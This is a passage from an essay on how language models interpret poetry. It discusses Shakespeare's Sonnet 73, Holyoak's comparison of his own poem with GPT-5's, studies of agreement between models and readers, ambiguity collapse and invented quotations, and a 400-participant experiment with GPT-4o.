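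But this concerns whether a model's own sentences mean anything, not whether its account of a human poem is correct. On Knapp and Michaels's theory, the words of Sonnet 73 have a meaning because Shakespeare wrote them, no matter who or what explains them. If waves left "late means lately" on a beach, a passer-by could look up "late" and find that this was right.

A strict intentionalist would reply that only the passer-by could be right, because the waves made no claim. That seems fair, and it means that a student who hands in a model's interpretation of Sonnet 73 has made the claim and must be able to defend it.

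### Whether a reading needs someone who has lived

Sonnet 73 is about getting old and losing someone. A reader who has experienced either has a reason to care which interpretation is right, and may notice things that others miss. A model has no such experience, so the objection to calling its explanation a reading is that it can describe the poem's feelings only by drawing on what other people have written.

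The psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak, who co-wrote the study of Serbian metaphors, makes a similar argument about writing poems. In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025) describes how he wrote "The Sifter" at 75. The poem compares searching a failing memory to searching through ashes. His family's house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of other houses. The poem took him three and a half months.

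GPT-5 wrote a poem from the same line of a television drama in a few seconds. Two expert readers both identified the machine's poem without being told which was which. Holyoak calls it "altogether devoid of literary merit" and argues that an AI system has no emotions to communicate and no self to express. He compares art to a footprint, which is genuine only if a foot made it, unlike a shoe, which can be anything that protects a foot.

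Holyoak asked GPT-5 to interpret "The Sifter", a poem that had never been online. GPT-5 described a change from building to sifting and interpreted "last year's first snowflake" as a past that nobody can recover. It also noted that the poem ends by looking forward, with a newborn's questioning gaze. Holyoak said of the interpretation, "I see nothing I would dispute."

That is impressive for an unpublished poem, although even an indisputable interpretation can leave a lot out. GPT-5's interpretation included the contrast between the long formal stanzas and the short bare ones, which Holyoak considers the decision that made the poem possible. It omitted the rhyme in the long stanzas and the question of who "you" is, although Holyoak chose the word partly to leave open whether the speaker is addressing himself. The phrase "dialogue of eyes" describes the ending in both GPT-5's interpretation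 and Holyoak's own account, where he puts it in quotation marks. If he took it from GPT-5, the model influenced how he described his own poem.

Holyoak does not ask whether it matters who or what produced an interpretation. It doesn't matter if readers want help seeing what is in a poem. He seems to have treated GPT-5's interpretation this way, since he wanted a more objective view than his own. But only a person can tell readers what the poem meant to someone who had lost a house.

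The best reply to the objection is that critics judge an interpretation by its evidence, whoever produced it. In Thai and Iyyer's test, where the task is to find the quotation missing from a critic's paragraph, a human expert and Gemini 2.5 Pro once chose the same wrong passage. Both took the paragraph to be introducing a quotation about a jury's response. Thai and Iyyer present this as a reasonable alternative, which should hold for Gemini as much as for the expert. Experience can also mislead, since a reader who cares deeply about the fate of English Catholics may find Paulin's reading of Sonnet 73 more convincing than the evidence justifies.

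*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) draws on works including John Guillory's *On Close Reading* (2025) for the view that interpreting is valuable in itself. Even an excellent reading by a model can't give a student the experience of working one out.

### How much models agree with one another

If readers' lives affect what they notice, different readers should notice different things, and models might all notice much the same things. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, tested this on 120 web documents by comparing the sentences people had highlighted for their own purposes with the sentences that 18 models ranked as most important.

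In a typical document of 70 sentences, they compared choices of 14. Two readers had about four of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly nine. Much of this overlap came from choosing sentences of similar length in similar positions, so the researchers subtracted it. Converting their scores to sentences gives these figures for the remaining overlap:

| Pair | Extra sentences in common, out of 14 |
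|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o and a second run of GPT-4o | 1.4 |
| Two different models (median) | 1.3 |
| Two readers | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4's choices vary between runs, but they match those of a rival company's model about twice as much as GPT-4o's choices match from one run to the next. Newer models also agree with each other more, with agreement of 0.8 sentences between two models from 2024 and 2.5 between two from 2026. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did.

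The comparison is not quite fair, because only the models had instructions to judge importance. A reader may highlight a sentence just to quote it at work. The researchers also compared each model's top choices with a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they treated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 like the readers, the gap between models and people halved. Both researchers work for Glasp, which runs a highlighting service. The study used web pages, so the results may not hold for poems.

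Evidence from metaphors is weaker. A 2025 study, "Artificial Hivemind", asked 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor about time, and found that the answers fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study had no human answers for comparison. People might also repeatedly compare time to a river.

Nobody seems to have measured how much models' readings of the same poem vary. Researchers could collect 20 interpretations of an obscure poem from each of several models and one from each of 20 students, then count the different arguments in each group. It would be good if the models agreed on what "late" means in Sonnet 73, but more worrying if they agreed on which line matters most, especially if many students relied on the same few models.

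### Lost ambiguity and invented quotations

A reading can hide disagreement if it presents one possible meaning as the only one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. This cuts short the debate through which people would normally settle the term's meaning. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't show how often this happens with poems. It also acknowledges that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful.

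Foster and colleagues found that models did this with "Drop the lore man", but test designers are partly responsible, because the Arabic test and Fig-QA allow only one meaning. Training a model to do well on such tests would teach it to ignore ambiguity.

*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) argues that models' explanations tend to blend several views into one summary and present it as neutral, with little sign that scholars disagree. In Sonnet 73, for instance, stating only that the choirs allude to the dissolved monasteries would give the usual view but omit the reasons for doubting it.

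Inventing evidence is a more serious fault. *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature* (2024) reports that ChatGPT usually made up convincing quotations when asked to find an author's references to Greek mythology. When it was given the passage, its analysis tended to be correct and was often more thorough than manual annotation. NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies, tended to miss references instead of inventing them.

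Those results are two years old, and current models may invent far fewer quotations. A false quotation is also one of the easiest mistakes to catch, because anyone with the text can search for it. It is harder to notice when a model quotes the right line but ignores another that contradicts its argument.

### Four hundred readers with and without GPT-4o

Most readers won't check a model's interpretation that carefully, so it matters how seeing it affects their own interpretation. Zhi and colleagues gave 400 online participants three poems, including Linda Pastan's "Love Poem" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". For each poem, participants picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice and an element of style, then explained their effects. Some worked alone, some saw one answer from GPT-4o, and some could view up to three. Two graders trained in English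 literature marked the participants' answers.

| Average | No AI | One AI answer | Up to three AI answers | GPT-4o's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation (1–5) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Writing (1–5) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | – |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 | – |

A single AI answer improved people's interpretations and increased their enjoyment, though the gains in enjoyment and confidence were clear only among people who had never taken a college humanities course. Three answers also improved interpretations but did not increase enjoyment, and they made people who had taken such a course less confident. One participant called the AI "a threat that I had to do better than".

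Copying explains part of the improvement. In the group that saw one answer, 15% of responses were identical to GPT-4o's. Without them, the group's average for interpretation would be about 2.3, still well above the average for people who worked alone. But many of the other responses probably borrowed ideas too, since even those that Zhi and colleagues classed as having low overlap could share more than half their words with GPT-4o's.

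Two responses to "Love Poem" show what earned marks. In the poem, a couple stand beside a flooded creek and have to grab each other to stay safe. GPT-4o chose the phrase "dangerous banks" and explained it as a metaphor for "the boundaries within a relationship". One participant reworded this explanation and got 4 for interpretation. Another participant got 2 for choosing "every scruple" and explaining that the water, like love, sweeps away doubts as well as objects.

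The second response is short and plainly written, but it explains why an abstract word appears among the things a creek carries away. GPT-4o's explanation is more polished but fits the poem less well, because in the poem the danger brings the couple together. If graders often preferred answers like GPT-4o's, some of the improvement in the table may come from answers sounding more like a critic's.

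People who reported using the AI scored higher but enjoyed the poems less. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, but participants chose whether to use the AI, and those who disliked a poem may have been more willing to copy its answer. In the one-answer group, participants said they hadn't used the AI for more than half the responses, and these still averaged 2.2 for interpretation. Seeing an example may have shown participants what kind of answer to write.

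The experiment can't show whether anyone became a better reader, because participants never had to interpret a new poem without help afterwards. The three AI answers also covered different features of the poem and didn't contradict one another, so we don't know how people would respond to conflicting readings.

### Glosses, allusions and readings to dispute

None of these arguments rules out using a model to gloss a difficult text. Brooks accepted paraphrase as an aid, and a reader who knows that "late" means lately is better prepared for the experience he valued. It makes sense to ask the model for several likenesses in a metaphor instead of "the meaning", since Davidson and Empson would both expect more than one. In a text as old as Donne's, a word that looks like a metaphor may have been literal, which is worth checking first.

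Models are also useful for finding possible allusions, particularly in long texts where a person would miss some. The prompt should leave room for doubt. Cameron, for example, told models to answer "uncertain" or "no allusion" rather than invent one. A critic then has to decide whether each echo counts as an allusion. Knapp and Michaels would ask whether the author intended it, while Wimsatt and Beardsley would ask whether it contributes to the poem. A model can help gather evidence on either question.

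A model's full interpretation is most useful when readers argue with it. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* suggests that students treat AI explanations as provisional study notes and check them against the text and published scholarship. Zhi and colleagues recommend offering AI help only after readers have spent some time with the poem, but they didn't test this.

A class on Sonnet 73 could combine the two suggestions. Students would write their own interpretations first, then read a model's and look for a line that the model's interpretation can't explain. If it describes the poem as a lament about old age, for example, they could ask why the young man's love grows stronger at the end.
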